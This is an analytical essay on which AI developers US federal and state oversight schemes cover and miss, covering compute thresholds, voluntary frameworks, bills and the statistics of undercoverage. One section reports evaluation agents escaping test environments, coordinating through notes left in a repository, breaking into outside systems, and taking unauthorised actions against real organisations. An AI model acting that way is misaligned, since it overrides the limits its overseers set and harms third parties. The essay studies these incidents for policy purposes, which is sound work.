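# Who AI Oversight Misses When It Watches Only Established Developers

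## How oversight schemes choose whom to watch, and how to measure what they miss

AI oversight schemes are laws, agreements and voluntary programmes through which governments collect information from the organisations that build AI models. A developer under a scheme may have to notify a regulator before it trains a large model, test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan, or report serious incidents. Most schemes place these duties on a few large companies. Many other organisations and individuals train, alter and release models, and most of them report to nobody. A scheme's coverage gap consists of the developers and models outside it, together with their share of the risk.

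The number of developers an oversight scheme leaves out doesn't show how much harm comes from their models. A list of six companies could exclude more than 99% of developers and still cover most of the danger, or it could miss most of it. The reports from the six companies would look the same in either case.

### Four ways to build a list

Most AI rules pick out developers with a threshold. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives closer scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Other fields have long used thresholds. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under federal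 labour law. For AI, the quantity can describe the developer (its number of employees), the resources spent on the model (computing or money), the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws) or its impact (how many people use it). Bommasani and colleagues warn that a threshold based on number of employees could leave out Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which have relatively few, and include huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out.

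A registry is an official list on which everyone in a line of business, whatever their size, must enter themselves, their models or their services. It can cover much smaller developers than a threshold can, but it grows only as fast as developers come forward or officials find them. Lawmakers can also combine a registry with a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes proposals for registration or licensing in which a threshold would trigger the duty to register.

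Under government designation, an official names a particular developer or model, which helps only if somebody has already noticed it. The European Union's AI Act sets a numerical threshold, but the European Commission may also designate models that fall below it, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models.

Some lists include only developers that sign up voluntarily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. No statute obliges a developer to agree. Whether a developer joins a list of this kind depends more on its attitude than on its size. In July 2025 Meta, one of the largest developers, declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the trade news site PPC Land reported. The AI Act still bound Meta, because signing the code is only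 one way to comply with the Act. When a scheme has no such law behind it, a developer that refuses to sign is left off the list.

### Training compute, and why regulators chose it

Nearly all AI thresholds so far use training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is a total rather than a speed. One Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion of these operations a second, so a week at that rate comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

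For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 arises because each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of text:

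6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Another model in the same document has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute is higher, at 1.3 × 10²³. The Commission favors this measure partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single figure. Both models are far below the thresholds for the heaviest duties, which are 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and were 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

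Heim and Koessler give several reasons for choosing this measure. Compute roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Compute can also be estimated before training starts, because a developer can work out N and D from its plans, whereas test results come only after training and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this timing matters to lawmakers because developers can't follow a rule about training data if they learn only after release that it applied to them.

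The other major advantage of a high compute threshold is that it spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ training run costs about $7 million, and for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, using a low 2024 rental price for chips and counting only the final run. University groups and most startups do not spend that much, and the firms that do can usually afford a compliance department. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that if audits covered more companies, small startups that could not get through even a light audit might give up on launching a product.

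Regulators also have limited capacity. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raising the EU's threshold tenfold so that evaluators can keep up. Lowering a threshold quickly increases the number of models it covers. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time the article appeared.

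A compute threshold is partly meant to keep the list of developers under oversight short, but whether that is safe depends on what models below the threshold can do. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for such thresholds to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. The second condition may not hold. The Institute for Law & AI article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. Some dangerous models also never needed much compute. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands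 of candidates in under six hours.

A developer can also shift computing from training to use by letting a finished model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to this later computing. For reasons like these, even defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler, want to use them only as an initial filter, followed by closer study of the models they catch. This answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, but it does less about dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the closer study.

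### Models made from other models

Much of what lies below the line builds on somebody else's work. Anyone may download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the most capable closed ones. Once the weights are released, the original developer often cannot know who uses them or for what, so its reports cannot cover what others do with the model.

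Others very often fine-tune a developer's model, which means training it further, for instance on medical records or computer code. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the original training, yet they cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A derivative is any model that someone makes by fine-tuning another model, merging several, or otherwise altering one.

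Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which the student's developer can do without the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who obtained highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading models. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, because it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads abilities cheaply. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer need not include the compute used to train the teacher when calculating the student's training compute.

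### Exempt by design, non-filers and new entrants

A developer is exempt by design when the rule leaves it out on purpose. For example, a three-person firm that spends a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning falls below every compute threshold, as the people who set the thresholds intended. Officials may know that such firms exist, but to cover them, lawmakers would have to change the rule and accept the burden on small firms that they had tried to avoid.

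A non-filer is a body that the rule covers but that never reports and is unknown to the regulator. Changing the threshold does nothing about non-filers. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them, and the "null compliance" that followed. Outsiders cannot tell a firm that has nothing to report from one that has ignored the rule. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared training runs as a separate problem from false figures in a declaration, and suggest other ways of finding them: identity checks by cloud companies on their largest customers, a database of big chip clusters, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring for models that perform far better than their known compute would explain. They doubt that any of this could be comprehensive without new laws or international agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of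 AI Compute* finds that the EU, the US and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking that developers have disclosed all the relevant training runs.

A new entrant is a developer that becomes important after officials have set the list or the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can produce an influential and possibly risky model. Oversight misses such a developer because the list is out of date, even if the rule was sensible when it was written and every firm on the list is honest. Regular reviews can fix this, and a short list of named companies needs them more often than a general rule does.

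Oversight can miss the same firm for more than one reason. Suppose a startup is exempt in March because its models are small. In June it trains a much larger model and crosses the compute threshold for reporting, but it never calculates how much compute it used and files nothing. By autumn the model is popular. A regulator who asks why nobody had heard of the firm will find that its exemption had lapsed, that it never filed the required report, and that the list of developers to watch dated from the previous year.

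### Measuring the gap

Survey statisticians have dealt with incomplete lists for a long time. They call the list from which they draw a sample the frame, and they speak of undercoverage when, in the University of Michigan's *Coverage error* entry, members of the target population are missing from the frame. The resulting error in an average has an exact formula:

bias = (share not covered) × (mean of the covered − mean of the uncovered)

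The true average is a weighted average of the two groups' averages, so subtracting it from the covered group's average leaves this product. The bias is zero if either factor is zero.

When a survey misses some people, its error depends on how many it misses and how much they differ from the people it reaches. *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users* (Hsia, Zhao and Town, 2020) used telephone answers from 402,578 American adults to estimate the error if a health survey moved to the web and reached only internet users. About 15% of adults had not used the internet in the past month. Of these, 38.2% reported fair or poor health, against 14.8% of internet users, so a web survey would put the national figure 3.5 percentage points too low. Smoking rates were closer, at 19.7% and 15.4%, so missing the same 15% would cause an error of only 0.7 points. A web survey would overstate binge drinking,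 because internet users did more of it.

Hsia and colleagues could calculate all this because they had telephoned the people a web survey would miss. Measuring what a list misses requires information from outside the list. This is why the US Census Bureau compares a large household survey with an independent estimate of the population to judge the survey's coverage, as its *Coverage Rates Definitions* explain. No such estimate exists for AI developers, though comparing several overlapping lists can sometimes give a rough one.

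The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a scheme covers 6 large labs, each with 2 serious incidents a year, and misses 2,000 smaller developers, each with an average of one every 200 years. The labs have 12 incidents a year and the smaller developers have 10, so the scheme covers 0.3% of developers and 55% of incidents.

The formula gives a bias of 0.997 × (2 − 0.005), or about 1.99 incidents per developer. Anyone who took the six labs as typical would overstate the average rate some 180 times, since the true figure is 0.011. Yet anyone who simply added up the reported incidents would get 12 when the true total was 22. The list makes the average far too high and the total far too low. For public safety the total matters more, and it depends heavily on the rate among the 2,000:

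| Incidents a year per uncovered developer (invented) | Incidents outside the scheme | Total incidents | Share inside the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1 | 13 | 92% |
| 0.002 | 4 | 16 | 75% |
| 0.005 | 10 | 22 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 40 | 52 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 112 | 11% |

The scheme misses little in the top row and nearly everything in the bottom row, yet the regulator receives the same twelve reports from the same six labs in every row. *Impact of methodological "shortcuts" in conducting public health surveys*, a study of a vaccination survey, recommends trying a range of plausible values when nobody has data on the missing group, to see whether the conclusion holds across them, and here it does not.

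To narrow the range, the regulator would have to look outside the list. Suppose it picked 100 of the 2,000 developers at random and followed them for a year, and that incidents occur independently. If the true rate were 0.05, it would expect five incidents, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. At 0.005 the chance of seeing none would be about 61%, and at 0.0005 it would be 95%. A year with no incidents would therefore nearly rule out the worst row of the table, but it would not distinguish the middle row from the best one. Rates up to about 0.03 would remain plausible, and at 0.03 the scheme would be catching one incident in six.

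The example also assumes that every incident is equally bad and every small developer equally risky, and neither is likely. An average of 0.005 incidents per developer per year could mean that all 2,000 carry the same slight risk, or that ten have an incident every year and the other 1,990 never do. In the second case, the regulator would gain far more from finding those ten than from sending forms to everybody.

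## US federal schemes: from a compute rule to agreements with a few companies

### The 2023 order and its two compute lines

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the work, its protection of the weights against theft, and the results of its safety tests. No known model had used that much compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, used about a fifth as much. Because the rule covered plans, a company could have to report long before it finished such a model.

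The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA or proteins). A genome model needs far less compute than a chatbot but could still help somebody design a pathogen. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²³ operations costs about $70,000, so the biology threshold covered university groups and startups, which the general threshold was meant to spare. The biology threshold would not have applied to MegaSyn, the tool that proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules, because MegaSyn works on small molecules rather than sequences.

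In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

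The largest labs kept working with the government after that. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new systems before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

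Small makers of biology models had no such arrangement to fall back on. EvolutionaryScale, a startup, reported about 10²⁴ operations for the largest version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024. That is ten times the biology line and a hundredth of the general one. In February 2025, a month after the revocation, the nonprofit Arc Institute released Evo 2, a genome model that anyone can download. It has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence, so the usual formula gives:

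6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Arc would have had to report to the government if the order had stayed in force, but without it, Arc didn't have to. Its researchers voluntarily left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The main remaining federal check applied later, to purchases of synthetic DNA, which federally funded laboratories were supposed to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. Screening may stop a dangerous order, but officials can't use it to find out which models exist or who is training them.

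### A secret test of hacking ability

On 2 June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which contains no compute threshold. Officials are to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out its use to create a mandatory licence.

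A test of ability avoids one weakness of compute thresholds, since a cheap model that is good at hacking can score as high as an expensive one. But someone has to run the test. Under the order, a developer of any size can ask the government whether a model under development would be covered. A small firm that never asks may never find out, because the threshold is classified and the firm cannot compare its own results with it. The benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so a genome model would score nothing on it, however dangerous its other uses.

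The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also criticises the arrangement in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside body with the technical skill to catch mistakes checks the result. If the threshold is too high, outsiders cannot tell which models it lets through.

The administration finished the voluntary framework for these reviews by its 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier. On 4 August officials discussed the framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The officials did not publish it, so outsiders know about its coverage only from people who spoke to reporters.

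Three people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026) that the White House reviews would focus on the best products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026) reports that a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and presents a national security risk. According to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

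The open-weight exemption is not in the executive order, which refers to AI models and developers in general. The order's procedure does suit closed models better. A company can show a closed model to the government, then to a few hospitals and banks, and only later to everybody, but once it has posted a model's weights online, it can't restrict access again. That is a reason to review open-weight models earlier rather than exempt them. The exemption also covers models that already worry officials. Nolan observes that it seems to apply to releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose open-weight models trail the American frontier by only months.

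The government can still study these models even though they are exempt from the framework. Its testers can download an open-weight model and run the benchmark on it without asking the developer, which they cannot do with a closed model. But they lose the chance to examine the model before release, when the developer could still add safeguards or hold it back.

Smaller developers are divided about whether being left out helps them. They face fewer obstacles than the leaders they are trying to catch, but some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Companies that work with open weights were not sure whether they could submit a model. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that any company officials did not brief would also have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms.

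In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their complaint that secrecy favours the biggest labs, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The White House had still not released the text on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The framework appears to have still been unpublished in early December.

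### Six signatures and two deadlines

The next scheme named its members openly. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor does the same, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The risks to be monitored include biological and chemical threats, which the hacking benchmark omits, and models that enter computer systems without permission.

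On 3 December the White House announced a timetable for the companies. By 31 December they are to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place, according to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

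The Accord has no threshold, so a new company does not come under it by growing; it has to be invited and sign. The voluntary lists also differ. Microsoft agreed in May to federal testing before release but is not among the Accord's six signatories. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out AI safety standards, which, according to the text, may one day become law. If they do, much smaller companies will have to follow rules written by six very large ones.

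### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed turning parts of this into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, introduced in July. It returns to the figure of 10²⁶ operations, which several states have also used, and adds tests of money:

| Tier in the July bill | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
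|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A very large one must also undergo assessment by a licensed verification organisation. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended this narrow scope in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the field.

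A developer has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier. Suppose a startup has raised $4 billion and spent $3 billion of it on a model trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations, but has no revenue yet. It is not a large frontier developer, so it need not publish a plan or hire an auditor. If it then starts selling the model and soon passes $50 million in revenue, it has another 90 days to comply. A new entrant's most active months could therefore fall before its main duties begin.

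Fine-tuners face even lighter requirements. The bill adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, so on one reading a three-person firm that alters a very large open-weight model has its own frontier model. But the firm will never spend $1 billion, so the duties of the upper tiers will never apply to it.

The bill probably doesn't cover specialised biology models. A frontier model must be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that reads and writes genomes would be unlikely to meet that definition, however much compute was used to train it. Yet the bill lists help with biological weapons among the catastrophic risks it is meant to reduce. Biden's order had a separate compute threshold for biology models, but the July bill has no equivalent.

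The bill also lets the regulator raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. One reason to raise them is that as chips get cheaper, more firms will cross 10²⁶, and some of their models will be harmless. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. At the pace of improvement cited earlier, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold in the two years between the bill's reviews. If dangerous models began to fall below the compute threshold, the regulator could not lower it. Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions as needed, in either direction.

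Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the powers in all three. Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test frontier models before anyone uses them, even the company's own staff. All three bills leave stronger state laws in force.

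These powers differ in how well they could extend beyond the leading labs. A licence requirement can apply to an unknown company, which would break the law by releasing a covered model without a licence. But the regulator has to learn of the release, and if the model is open-weight, copies will have spread by then. Resident evaluators give the government a much closer view, but it must know which companies to send them to and can staff only a limited number of offices. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into force, and open-weight developers could close the present gap with the frontier well before then.

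### How far the case for a short list goes

The best defence of all these short lists is that new dangers appear at the largest labs first. These labs have the most compute and many of the best researchers, so they will probably be the first to have a model that can plan a serious cyberattack. Evaluators who spend a month on a hundred small developers have a month less for the one model that may have a new and dangerous ability. Early access can also let a hospital or a software maker use the strongest model to find and repair its own weaknesses before attackers have anything like it.

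Events in the summer of 2026 gave this defence considerable support. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Nolan reports that two OpenAI researchers, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model had trouble with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial exploits and assigned work.

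Other leading labs had similar incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company's systems during a test. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its own evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, a release from Rep. Obernolte's office quoted Representative Erin Houchin on an advanced system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment.

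This is strong evidence that the largest labs need watching, and it makes sense to start with them. It is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because large labs are more likely to notice and report incidents. They keep detailed logs, employ security teams and expect questions from reporters and governments. A small developer whose agent got into a stranger's server might not notice, or might notice and tell nobody. The British tests are also limited, because nineteen actions by two leading models don't show how a weaker open-weight model would behave under the same conditions. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can do the same.

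The incidents also involved a company that is on none of the federal lists. The Meta model got onto the internet because Irregular, an outside firm running the evaluation, had set up the test environment incorrectly. Irregular said that Anthropic's disclosure the week before involved the same type of mistake. A small contractor's error can thus let a large lab's model out of its test environment.

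The OpenAI incident suggests that oversight may start too late even at the largest labs. The model was unreleased, and the trouble began about two months before the break-in. Under the August framework, officials reportedly asked companies for models that were nearly ready to launch, not early versions. A government reviewer following that procedure would probably have arrived too late to see the message board grow. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing this problem because its evaluators would test models before internal use.

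The risk of exempting later models also depends on how quickly defenders respond to the first dangerous one. The August framework reportedly covers models with state-of-the-art abilities, so the standard moves whenever a better model comes out. Last year's leader is then no longer state of the art, but it can still break into any system it could break into before, unless somebody has repaired the weakness. If defenders make good use of their early access, a model that reaches the same level eight months later will find fewer ways in, and exempting it may add little risk. If hospitals and local utilities patch slowly, the later model will be nearly as dangerous as the first one was, and many more people will be able to run it. Early access is less likely to help as much with biological threats, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus.

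The NSA could learn a good deal about the exempt models by downloading a sample of those with open weights, including fine-tuned ones from little-known developers, and running its existing classified benchmark on them. If they all scored far below the threshold, the short list would look much safer, at least for hacking. If several came close, the government would know which developers to contact. The biology models would need a different test, which the June order does not provide for.

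## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: compute plus revenue

While Congress considers its three bills, three states have passed laws on frontier AI. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the first duties under Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, and revenue determines which developers above it have heavier duties.

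SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. One of his objections was that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then convened a working group whose report on frontier AI became the basis for the new bill. SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, still uses model size as its first criterion.

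California's legislators exempted small developers deliberately. In their findings, at the start of the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they state that they aim to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also accept that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

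### Who has which duties under SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes. If a lab uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is a frontier model, even though neither stage alone reaches the threshold. Like the July bill in Congress, SB 53 counts only broad and general models as foundation models, which probably excludes specialised biology models.

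A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained such a model, or has started to train one and intends to use that much compute. It is a large frontier developer if it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue from its affiliates. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. SpaceX owns xAI, so SpaceX's revenue counts toward xAI's total. If a technology giant holds a minority stake in a start-up but does not control it, the giant's revenue does not count toward the start-up's total.

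| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model on release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
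| Publish summaries of risk assessments on release | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row weakens several of the rows above it. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical incident breaks the law, but SB 53 sets no fine for it. The main way to enforce that developer's duties is a lawsuit by an employee who suffered retaliation. Even for large developers, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million late in the legislative process, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company that has just passed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

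Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its model, including the release date, languages and intended uses, but not the training compute. Developers also don't have to tell the state when they cross 10²⁶ operations. A company that miscalculates its compute, or never calculates it, can therefore fail to file without officials noticing. An employee could report the violation, but SB 53 protects only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents, and a company that ignores the law may not employ any. The late amendments also removed protection for contractors.

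### Does a fine-tuner become a frontier developer?

Whether SB 53 treats a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model as a frontier developer depends on whose compute counts. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁴, or 1% of the original amount, to train it further on computer code. SB 53 adds fine-tuning to the original run, so the altered model has a total of 2.02 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the small firm has used a fiftieth of that.

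The firm would meet the condition only if the law counted the original lab's compute as the firm's own. The more natural reading is that it does not, because the definition refers to what the person has used. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since the rule for measuring a model includes the original training run and does not specify who must have carried it out. But that interpretation would make the words about what the person has used redundant, which courts usually try to avoid.

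The altered model is then a frontier model, but the firm that altered it has no duties. The original lab does not have to publish anything about the new version because it did not release that version. The lab must report critical incidents that involve "its frontier models", but SB 53 leaves open whether a copy altered by someone else is still one of them. The 15-day reporting period begins only when the lab discovers the incident, and the maker of an open-weight model may never learn of it.

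Two companies can also divide the work so that neither is covered. If one releases a base model trained with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the finished model exceeds the 10²⁶-operation threshold, but neither company reached it alone. A single lab that did the same training would be a frontier developer.

An earlier version of the Illinois bill had two sentences on who counts as the frontier developer of an altered model. If an unaffiliated person made the new version, the original developer would not count as its frontier developer. The person who made it would count if they met the definition's requirements for that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed by Senator Mary Edly-Allen on 21 May, deleted both sentences.

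The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the Senate later engrossed, covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model. It lacks California's phrase about what the person has used, so a claim that inherited compute counts would be slightly stronger in Illinois. But the likelier reading is still that someone who uses 1% of the compute has not trained the model with the other 99%, so the deletion probably did not bring fine-tuners into the law. It more clearly removed a statement that the original lab is not the developer of other people's versions.

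### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's law was originally broader. An earlier New York State Senate text defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, or one made by distilling such a model. The distillation clause could have covered quite small developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that legislators had agreed to amend it.

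The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the old definitions with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also describes the change from the cost of training to the Californian test. The new text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no clause on distillation, so a developer of a distilled model is covered only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations itself, far more than distillation normally takes. The change also matters for start-ups because the heavier duties now apply only to developers that already have high revenue, rather than depending on what a developer has spent.

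Unlike California, New York bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and main owners, and three contacts for officials. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). That adds up to $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

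This filing creates a registry, but it covers only developers that meet the revenue test that triggers the other heavy duties. New York will therefore have current contact details for companies that were already easy to find, but not for a start-up that has just trained its first very large model.

Illinois copied the filing requirement and became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the risk frameworks do not begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) covers the fines.

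| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
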